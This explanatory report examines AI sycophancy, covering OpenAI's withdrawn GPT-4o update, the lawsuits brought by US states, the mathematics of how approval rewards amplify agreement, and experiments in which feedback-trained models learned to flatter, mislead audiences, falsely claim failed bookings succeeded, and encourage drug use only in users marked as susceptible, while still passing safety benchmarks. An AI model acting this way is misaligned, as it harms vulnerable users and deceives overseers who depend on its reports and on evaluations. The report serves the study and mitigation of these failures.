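The most serious harm that people attribute to GPT-4o extends beyond those four days. In March, Altman and other executives began getting strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish how common such crises were or whether a less flattering model would have prevented them, but they are a good reason to treat sycophancy as more than an annoyance.

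After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people regret following bad advice. It would help less when someone enjoys the flattery for months, because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

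### Whether OpenAI was trying to increase engagement

Some critics think that OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more, and that the chatbot became flattering because flattery brings people back. There is evidence for part of this. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. The tracking was controversial among employees who didn't see why usage should matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. According to the four unnamed employees, HH did better on it.

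OpenAI had also had a warning about the danger. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using one of its language models, and some users became very dependent on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, thought this was risky, while other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her statement is evidence of what people at the company knew, but it doesn't show what they were aiming for.

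OpenAI says it wanted a useful assistant and relied too heavily on approval as a sign of usefulness. The training details support this. OpenAI says it added a signal based on ratings of individual replies, and in neither of its accounts does it mention a reward for longer conversations or return visits. Weaker evidence is that OpenAI withdrew a version that apparently increased daily use, since ChatGPT was being widely mocked online and keeping the update would have been bad for business too.

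Thumbs-up clicks were part of the reward in training, so they affected the model's weights directly. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI used return visits only afterwards, when it compared the finished candidates to choose which one to release. This is a much weaker use of engagement than Chai's selection of every reply, because OpenAI was choosing one model from a handful and couldn't create flattery that none of them had. The choice could still have a considerable effect over many updates if each new version starts from one that did well on the same measure.

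On the available evidence, approval probably did most to make HH sycophantic, and approval and engagement together probably led OpenAI to release it. The evidence is too weak to conclude that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to maximise engagement. But the episode was not only a mistake about approval, because a version's effect on daily use also counted in its favour. OpenAI has not published the weights of the different reward signals or the A/B results for the rejected candidates, which would settle much of the disagreement.

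### What the companies say about engagement

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI counted return visits as a sign of usefulness but played down time spent, writing that less time in ChatGPT often means that it worked. The company argued that its interests match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to keep subscribing. It also introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions.

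If the employees' account is correct, HH would have passed a test based on return visits. Return visits are probably a better measure than time spent, since a slow or confusing chatbot can also keep people busy, but they don't distinguish users who were flattered from users who got real help. Monthly return might separate the two groups better, because by then bad advice has had time to cause problems, but a short A/B test can't measure it.

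In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may simply use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, but it does show that heavy use isn't good evidence that a product is helping.

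Both OpenAI and Anthropic also publish standards for how their models should behave. OpenAI says its standard, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company had already identified sycophancy as something for ChatGPT to avoid before it released HH, but its release process had no test for it, and a reward based on clicks was pushing the model toward it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we go back to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel compelled to. This distinction is sensible, but a company can't draw it by counting return visits. It has to find out why people come back, for example by asking them later whether the advice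 was good, or by having someone read a sample of the conversations.

### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on media, tested both models with psychiatrists from Stanford University and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. However, GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

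OpenAI also analysed a sample of conversations after the release and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Among 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The article gives no comparable figures for GPT-4o, so these results don't show how much the new model helped.

Many users were unhappy with the change because they found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to shut GPT-4o down, but within days of GPT-5's launch, Altman said paying customers could keep it. In October, he announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

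That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees with access to the company's Slack, whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't name, he wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

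Such a goal is normal for a consumer product, and OpenAI could meet it by making ChatGPT faster or attracting new people. But the number of daily users is a measure of engagement, and the message linked it to complaints about a model that the company had made less flattering on purpose. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to make the next version more agreeable could have cited the goal, though nothing in the article shows that anyone did.

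GPT-4o itself remained in ChatGPT until 2026. In January, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still used it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them begged Altman to keep it, and thousands of messages about it filled the chat during one of his podcast appearances. Others tried to build their own versions with OpenAI's programming interface for developers. They argued that they couldn't connect in the same way with GPT-5.2, the newest model at the time, partly because of safeguards meant to discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that it had considered their preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing the newer models.

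The GPT-4o that these people wanted to save was not HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn in April 2025. Some of them may also have valued the model more for its warmth than for its agreement. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills, though some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend. A warm model can still tell someone that a business plan is bad, but it is hard for a company to keep the warmth and remove the agreement when a thumbs-up rewards both.

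The protests also show that the feedback a company gets depends on which users it listens to. In April 2025, the most vocal users hated a version that the average tester had liked, but four months later the most vocal users wanted a more affectionate model than the new default. An A/B test averages across people with different tastes, so the winning personality can still be wrong for many of them. OpenAI wrote in April that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Letting people choose a tone solves the problem of differing tastes, but a chatbot that always agrees may do the most harm to the people who most want one.

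### The state lawsuits of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's court. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. They say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged people to harm themselves or others. The courts have not yet ruled on any of these claims.

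Eight U.S. states suing OpenAI cite sycophancy as evidence of intent. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that Arizona says this applied to minors as well. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird accusing technology companies of using children as "lab rats" in a race to have the most users.

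Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare this part of the case to earlier suits against social media companies. Those suits led Meta to agree in August to an $18 billion settlement over harm to young people. Bernard and Hendrix also note that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints have long passages in common. The eight lawsuits are therefore not separate investigations that reached the same conclusion. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, which the states might be able to prove without showing that anyone trained ChatGPT to increase engagement.

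Other plaintiffs make the claim about engagement more bluntly. Florida sued in June, arguing that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to maximise engagement and subscription revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). Texas has also sued, calling the chatbot addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026), from a private suit on behalf of a man who nearly died, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to keep users talking".

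The same complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies had become skewed. The admission comes from the company's first account of the April update, where OpenAI calls the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to its focus on short-term feedback. This is damaging evidence about the quality of the replies, but much weaker evidence that the company was trying to maximise engagement, because the mistake OpenAI admits to was about users' approval.

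OpenAI responds that it works with outside experts and has built protections for young people into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders. It says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who wants policies for the whole industry and "not just one company".

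If the 15-minute figure is right, ChatGPT takes up little of the typical teenager's day. But the lawsuits mostly concern a small number of people who talked to it far more than that, and an average can stay low while a few users spend many hours. To answer the states on this point, OpenAI would have to publish how much time its heaviest users spend and what they talk about.

It is also unclear how much of the case concerns the current version of ChatGPT. Levy (2026), in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, reports that all the incidents in the complaints may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. In October, Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until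 it has a safe product for teenagers.

The states want court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages. Separately, in June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states for records on how it keeps users engaged and information on ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Those records might show whether engagement was a goal. If they include the reward weights and A/B results from April 2025, investigators could check OpenAI's account of the update against what its engineers saw at the time.

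## Why rewarding approval can favour agreement over truth

OpenAI partly blamed the flattery in its April 2025 update on users who click thumbs-up when ChatGPT agrees with them. This explanation requires that people reward agreement even when the user is wrong, and that training turns that preference into more agreement. The evidence on what people prefer is mixed, but the effect of such a preference on training is easier to work out because it follows from the mathematics of the reward.

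### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the preference in the company's training data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of replies that human raters had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Its predictions were correct for 71.3% of new pairs, making it about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

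Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

The same researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a tough test, since each agreeing reply was the one another reward model rated best out of 4,096 attempts, while people wrote the bare corrections by hand.

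Choosing the reply that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, made two forms of sycophancy less common. Some forms became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

A newer study from Meta finds that the preference is weak and depends on who does the rating. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that a model should agree with a user who is right. They had a Gemini model grade how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim was valid, in three public collections of human comparisons. The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

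| Collection | Who compares the replies | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Sharma and colleagues had used part of the first collection, where the preference is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. If most of the users it agrees with are right, a model trained on these comparisons could still learn that agreeing is rewarded in general, even when the user is wrong. The 23.4-point figure for Chatbot Arena is the most worrying because those voters judge replies to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up.

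### What users prefer

People have more at stake when the conversation is about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had judged that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

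The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. The endorsing chatbot left people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make up. People also rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source 6 to 9% more, depending on the experiment. They rated themselves 13% more likely to come back.

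These experiments didn't include a neutral chatbot, so people may have been avoiding disapproval more than seeking agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had 500 people try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, then asked which one they would most like to keep talking to. The agreeing one was chosen by 54.6%. The people who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Users can apparently prefer an agreeing chatbot without thinking it gives better advice, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether they felt understood or found the advice useful.

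Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal problems, chosen so that uncritical support could do harm. People with the agreeing chatbot felt increasingly understood, even though it stored nothing between sessions. They also continued to find their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral chatbot did. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real social life (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

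Waiting three weeks before asking users how satisfied they are, then, would not have removed the advantage of the agreeing chatbot.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues had compared the agreeing chatbot with one that disapproved, so part of the difference they found may have come from the disapproval.

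### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what happens when a model is trained with a reward model that scores agreeing replies somewhat higher. They start from the ideal result of preference training, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^( s · r ) and divides by Z to make the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and s, the optimisation strength, is the 1/β of the earlier formula.

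Now take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of A is then the share of replies that agree, and training changes it by

change in agreement = Cov₀( A, e^( s · r ) ) / Z

Cov₀ is the covariance over the starting model's replies. It is positive if agreeing replies tend to have larger weights e^(s·r) than the rest. After training, the average of A is E₀[A · e^(s·r)] / Z, where Z is E₀[e^(s·r)]. Subtracting the old average, E₀[A], leaves the covariance of A and e^(s·r), divided by Z. Since Z is positive, agreement with the false belief rises exactly when this covariance is positive.

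A second form of the result is easier to calculate with. If q is the share of agreeing replies before training, the share afterwards is

q · m₁ / ( q · m₁ + (1 − q) · m₀ )

where m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing replies and m₀ that of the others.

Suppose a user believes that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more reward than every correction. A reward model would learn this difference from raters who choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. With s = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, so the trained model agrees about 54% of the time.

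| Agreement before training | After training with s = 2 | After training with s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |

The effect practically disappears when the starting model is confident in what it knows, as Shapira and colleagues write, but only if the optimisation isn't too strong. A model that agrees only 1% of the time is fairly safe at s = 2. At s = 10, the same small advantage in reward multiplies its odds of agreeing by 148, so it agrees about 60% of the time.

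The rewards in this example are constant, but real rewards vary, and agreement can then become less common even if its average reward is higher. Suppose that all agreeing replies score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually good, scores 3. Corrections then average 0.3. With s = 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 34%, but with s = 2 it falls to 7%, because the exponential gives the few excellent corrections far more weight. Under strong optimisation, the result depends mostly on the highest-scoring replies of each kind, so a reward model that scores excellent corrections highly can reduce sycophancy even if it underrates ordinary ones.

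Best-of-N selection, which Chai used, has its own version of the theorem:

change in agreement = N · Cov₀( A, U^( N − 1 ) )

U is the reply's rank, expressed as the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher. Only the rank matters, so in the lightning example an advantage of 0.01 would have the same effect as one of 0.5. The software shows a correction only if all N replies are corrections. With N = 4 and 30% of the starting model's replies agreeing, this happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time, and the user sees an agreeing reply the other 76%.

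### From raters' choices to the reward

The theorem takes the reward as given. To explain where a reward for agreement comes from, Shapira and colleagues go back to the raters' comparisons. Comparisons between two agreeing replies, or between two corrections, can't tell a reward model which kind is better. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the average gap in reward between agreement and correction equals

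B = average of log[ P / (1 − P) ]

where P is the probability that raters prefer a given agreeing reply to a given correction.

This average can be negative even when raters usually choose agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.1, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average. The win rates that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report are therefore not enough to tell how a reward model trained on the same data would behave.

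Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason is common, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because that person certainly holds the belief. The Chatbot Arena result on invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but across all claims the preference for agreement was slightly stronger among Anthropic's crowdworkers. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up data is riskier than comparisons by independent raters.

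### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They turned quiz questions into prompts in which the user either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged a correct one ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then compared the average scores the reward models gave each group.

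The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones were no better. All three are small by current standards, and the companies that build the leading assistants don't publish their reward models.

The more important test was whether this tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. The researchers split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-N selection on another model's replies. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model had favoured it and less common on the others, as the theorem predicts. The result is less surprising because the same reward model scored the replies in both steps, although the replies came from different models.

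They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. It was more sycophantic afterwards over the full set of prompts, even though most prompts tilted towards correction. Counting tilted prompts is evidently not enough to predict the overall change, because the size of the tilt and the starting share of agreement also matter.

The 30 to 40% figure has some weaknesses. One system prompt told the model to support the user and never admit doubt, while the other told it to put accuracy first. The two groups of replies may therefore differ in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. A few prompts also contain no false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

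### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement, one can subtract the advantage. Shapira and colleagues propose the corrected reward

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y)

for prompts with a false belief, and leave the reward unchanged elsewhere. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is

λ = (1/s) · log( m₁ / m₀ )

or zero if this is negative. In the lightning example, λ comes to 0.5, exactly the advantage that agreeing replies had. Training then leaves agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained model least, as measured by KL divergence. It doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there at the start, and they haven't tried it in practice. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in which a similar penalty did make best-of-N replies less sycophantic.

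The developer needs an automatic detector that computes A for every reply during training. Agreement is often implicit, and a reply that politely avoids the question can be hard to tell from one that quietly endorses the user's view. Even small gaps in the detector can have a large effect. If it misses one in ten of the agreeing replies about lightning, agreement rises only from 30 to 33% with s = 2, but it rises to 87% with s = 10. In the second case, almost all the agreeing replies are of the kind the detector misses.

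The penalty also applies only where the user's belief is false, so the developer must know which beliefs are false. This is feasible for quiz questions, but when a user asks about a business plan or a family quarrel, working out which of their beliefs are false is most of the problem.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to rely less on human ratings and more on written rules or supervision by other models. But models used as judges can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched thousands of values and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that might lead a judge to favour sycophantic replies. They trained a small Llama model on the scores of judges instructed to either emphasise or suppress these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The effect was small even though the values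 were chosen to produce it, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised such agreement and sometimes lowered it.

Changing the input can have a larger effect than this training did. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points by putting a user profile before the question.

### An explanation without a reward for agreement

In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), Cheng and Reshidi, two economists at Florida State University, argue that sycophancy could benefit a company even if nobody liked it. They consider a company that advertises how reliable its model is to a user who doesn't know whether this holds for her own topic. The company wants her to believe it does, because she will leave if she stops believing it.

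Suppose she thinks her old car is worth $10,000, and the model finds evidence that points to $20,000. An honest model gives a weighted average,

answer = user's estimate + w · (evidence − user's estimate)

where w is close to 1 if the model's evidence is reliable. A model with w = 0.97 would answer $19,700. A weaker one with w = 0.3 should trust its evidence less and answer $13,000. Bold answers are therefore a sign of reliability, and a company with the weaker model has a reason to exaggerate. If users never check, the best policy in this example is to stretch the distance from the user's estimate by a factor of 1.8, for an answer of about $15,400. If users check a random quarter of answers, the factor falls to 1.19. Even if they check every answer it is still 1.06, so checking at a constant rate never makes honesty the best policy.

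The result changes if users mostly check answers that surprise them. A check hurts the weaker model even when it is honest, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. Users are less likely to check answers close to their own views, so the company gains by moving answers towards those views. Cheng and Reshidi calculate a case in which the chance of a check rises from zero for an unsurprising answer to a quarter for a very surprising one. The best policy is then sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates and exaggerates only the most surprising ones.

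On this account, taking approval out of the training reward would not remove the incentive to agree. Cheng and Reshidi argue that the account also explains why sycophancy differs between topics. They cite a finding by Çelebi and colleagues (2026) that models give in to a self-described expert more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. But the training explanation can also account for this. A model assigns high probability to its answers in elementary mathematics, so it rarely agrees with a mistake even before approval training, which leaves little agreement for that training to amplify.

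Cheng and Reshidi present a mathematical model without new data, and some of its assumptions are strong. It assumes that users know the company's policy for turning evidence into answers, and that the company chooses this policy to protect its reputation. It also represents an answer as a number, which suits estimating the price of a car better than praising a poem.

Users who check only surprising answers will catch a model's mistakes mainly when it has contradicted them. If they click thumbs-down whenever they catch a mistake, their ratings will favour agreement even if they don't enjoy being agreed with. Nobody seems to have tested this, but such ratings would produce a reward tilted towards agreement, the kind that Shapira and colleagues analyse.

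### When engagement favours a different reply

A chatbot that agrees with people can win their approval but also leave them with less reason to keep talking. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either the agreeing or the neutral chatbot. Those who got agreement felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers were interested in whether people would still want to talk to a friend, so the result is only indirect evidence about chatbot use. But if satisfied people stop writing, a reward for further messages, like Chai's, could discourage agreeable replies even when they earn a thumbs-up. A reward for return visits might still favour such replies, judging by what people told Cheng and colleagues.

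Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, describe a case where rewarding engagement favours telling users something they don't believe. In their mathematical model, which is still work in progress, an emotional-support chatbot knows how the user is doing and earns a reward only if she keeps talking. She keeps talking only if she thinks the probability that she needs support is at least x. Before the chatbot writes anything, she puts that probability at p, which is lower than x, so she is about to leave.

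The chatbot does best if it always tells users who need support that they need it, and tells the same to a fraction of those who are fine:

false alarms = [ p / (1 − p) ] · [ (1 − x) / x ]

If p is 20% and x is 50%, the chatbot gives false alarms to a quarter of healthy users. If it gave more, its warnings would not be credible enough to keep anyone talking. 40% of users stay, compared with 20% if the chatbot were honest. Sceptical users, who have a higher x, get fewer false alarms. So do users with some insight into their own state. If their own impression is right 80% of the time, the false alarm rate among healthy users drops from 25% to about 6%.

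On Pahuja and colleagues' scale, users in this example average 0.4 points with either the deceptive chatbot or no chatbot, and would average 0.5 with an honest one. Their conclusion that the deception doesn't make users worse off on average is therefore true only in comparison with having no information from the chatbot. Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would do little to encourage these false alarms, since few people who feel fine would enjoy hearing that they are not.

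## Experiments that train models on user feedback and audience reaction

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) predicted in *Truthful AI* that language models trained on people's reactions to their output would produce some falsehoods, even if the companies training them never intended it. A company might reward its model for adverts that lead to sales, headlines that people click on or political adverts that bring in donations. Evans and colleagues didn't expect such reactions to punish falsehoods reliably, because people can quickly judge whether a statement is witty or appealing but need longer to find out whether it is true. A company that later noticed the problem might have little incentive to fix it if the model was doing well.

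Researchers have since trained models on rewards of this kind. They worked with small models and often used other language models to simulate users. But unlike Chai in its live tests, they also checked whether the models' output was false or harmful.

### Winning over customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter instruct models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay truthful. A model wrote two versions of each message from a product description, a biography or an article. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different backgrounds, commenting on both versions and choosing one as each person.

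The simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, is supervised fine-tuning on the version that most of the audience chose. The other, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. It minimises

L = − log p(m* | a) − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here, a is the source text, m₁ and m₂ are the two versions, m* is the one the majority chose, and tᵢ is the comment from audience member i. The model can learn from the comments which parts of a pitch worked, which it can't learn from a choice alone.

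El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models compete on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to check the messages against their sources. These are the results for text feedback:

| Contest | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
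| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in the posts. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful.

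The increases also vary a lot in size. Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, but its misleading sales pitches rose only from about 9 to 13. It also hardly sold any better, so the sales result shows very little. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The abstract's election figures also combine results from two different models.

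The simulated audience saw only the messages, not the sources, so it couldn't penalize invented details. In one pitch for a watch case, a trained model described the material as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description doesn't mention but which might appeal to customers. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, a trained model changed the death toll from 78 to 80, which is unlikely to have made the post more engaging. Some of the errors may therefore be side effects of fine-tuning rather than something the audience rewarded. El and Zou could have tested this by training another model on randomly chosen messages, but they don't report such a test.

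A repeat of the experiment used a second audience, described to GPT-4o-mini by age, sex, education, income and similar traits. The models again learned to win. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric rose by almost a fifth on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. False social media posts became less common in three of the four combinations of model and training method. The link between winning and falsehood evidently depends on the audience.

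### When only a few users reward bad advice

An average over an audience can hide what happens to particular people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, about six months before OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained it in four settings:

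| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and will give better ratings after trying it | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards trying it |
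| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), which resembles DPO but needs only single replies marked good or bad instead of pairs. They then repeated the process with the updated model. A company that regularly retrains its chatbot on users' ratings would be doing much the same.

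Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had been through safety training and rarely behaved this way outside the political setting. This is not very surprising when every user rewards the behaviour, so Williams and colleagues made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement. The model also received notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

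Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks a model trained on 10% susceptible users whether a small dose would help him through the week. The two versions of him differ only in how the notes describe him. If they describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model tells him to take the dose. If they describe him as willing to examine what his addiction does to his family, the model challenges the idea and offers to help him find other ways to cope.

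The word "gullible" might have given the model too much help, so the researchers tried other cues. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the users who liked red even faster than it had learned from the notes about gullibility. In another version, half the users were susceptible but both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. To do this, a model needs only some detail that predicts which reply will earn a better rating, not a concept of a vulnerable person.

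### Remedies that made the problem harder to see

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Models trained without the safety data often scored about the same as the original model on these tests, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. A company relying on such tests could have released the model without noticing anything wrong.

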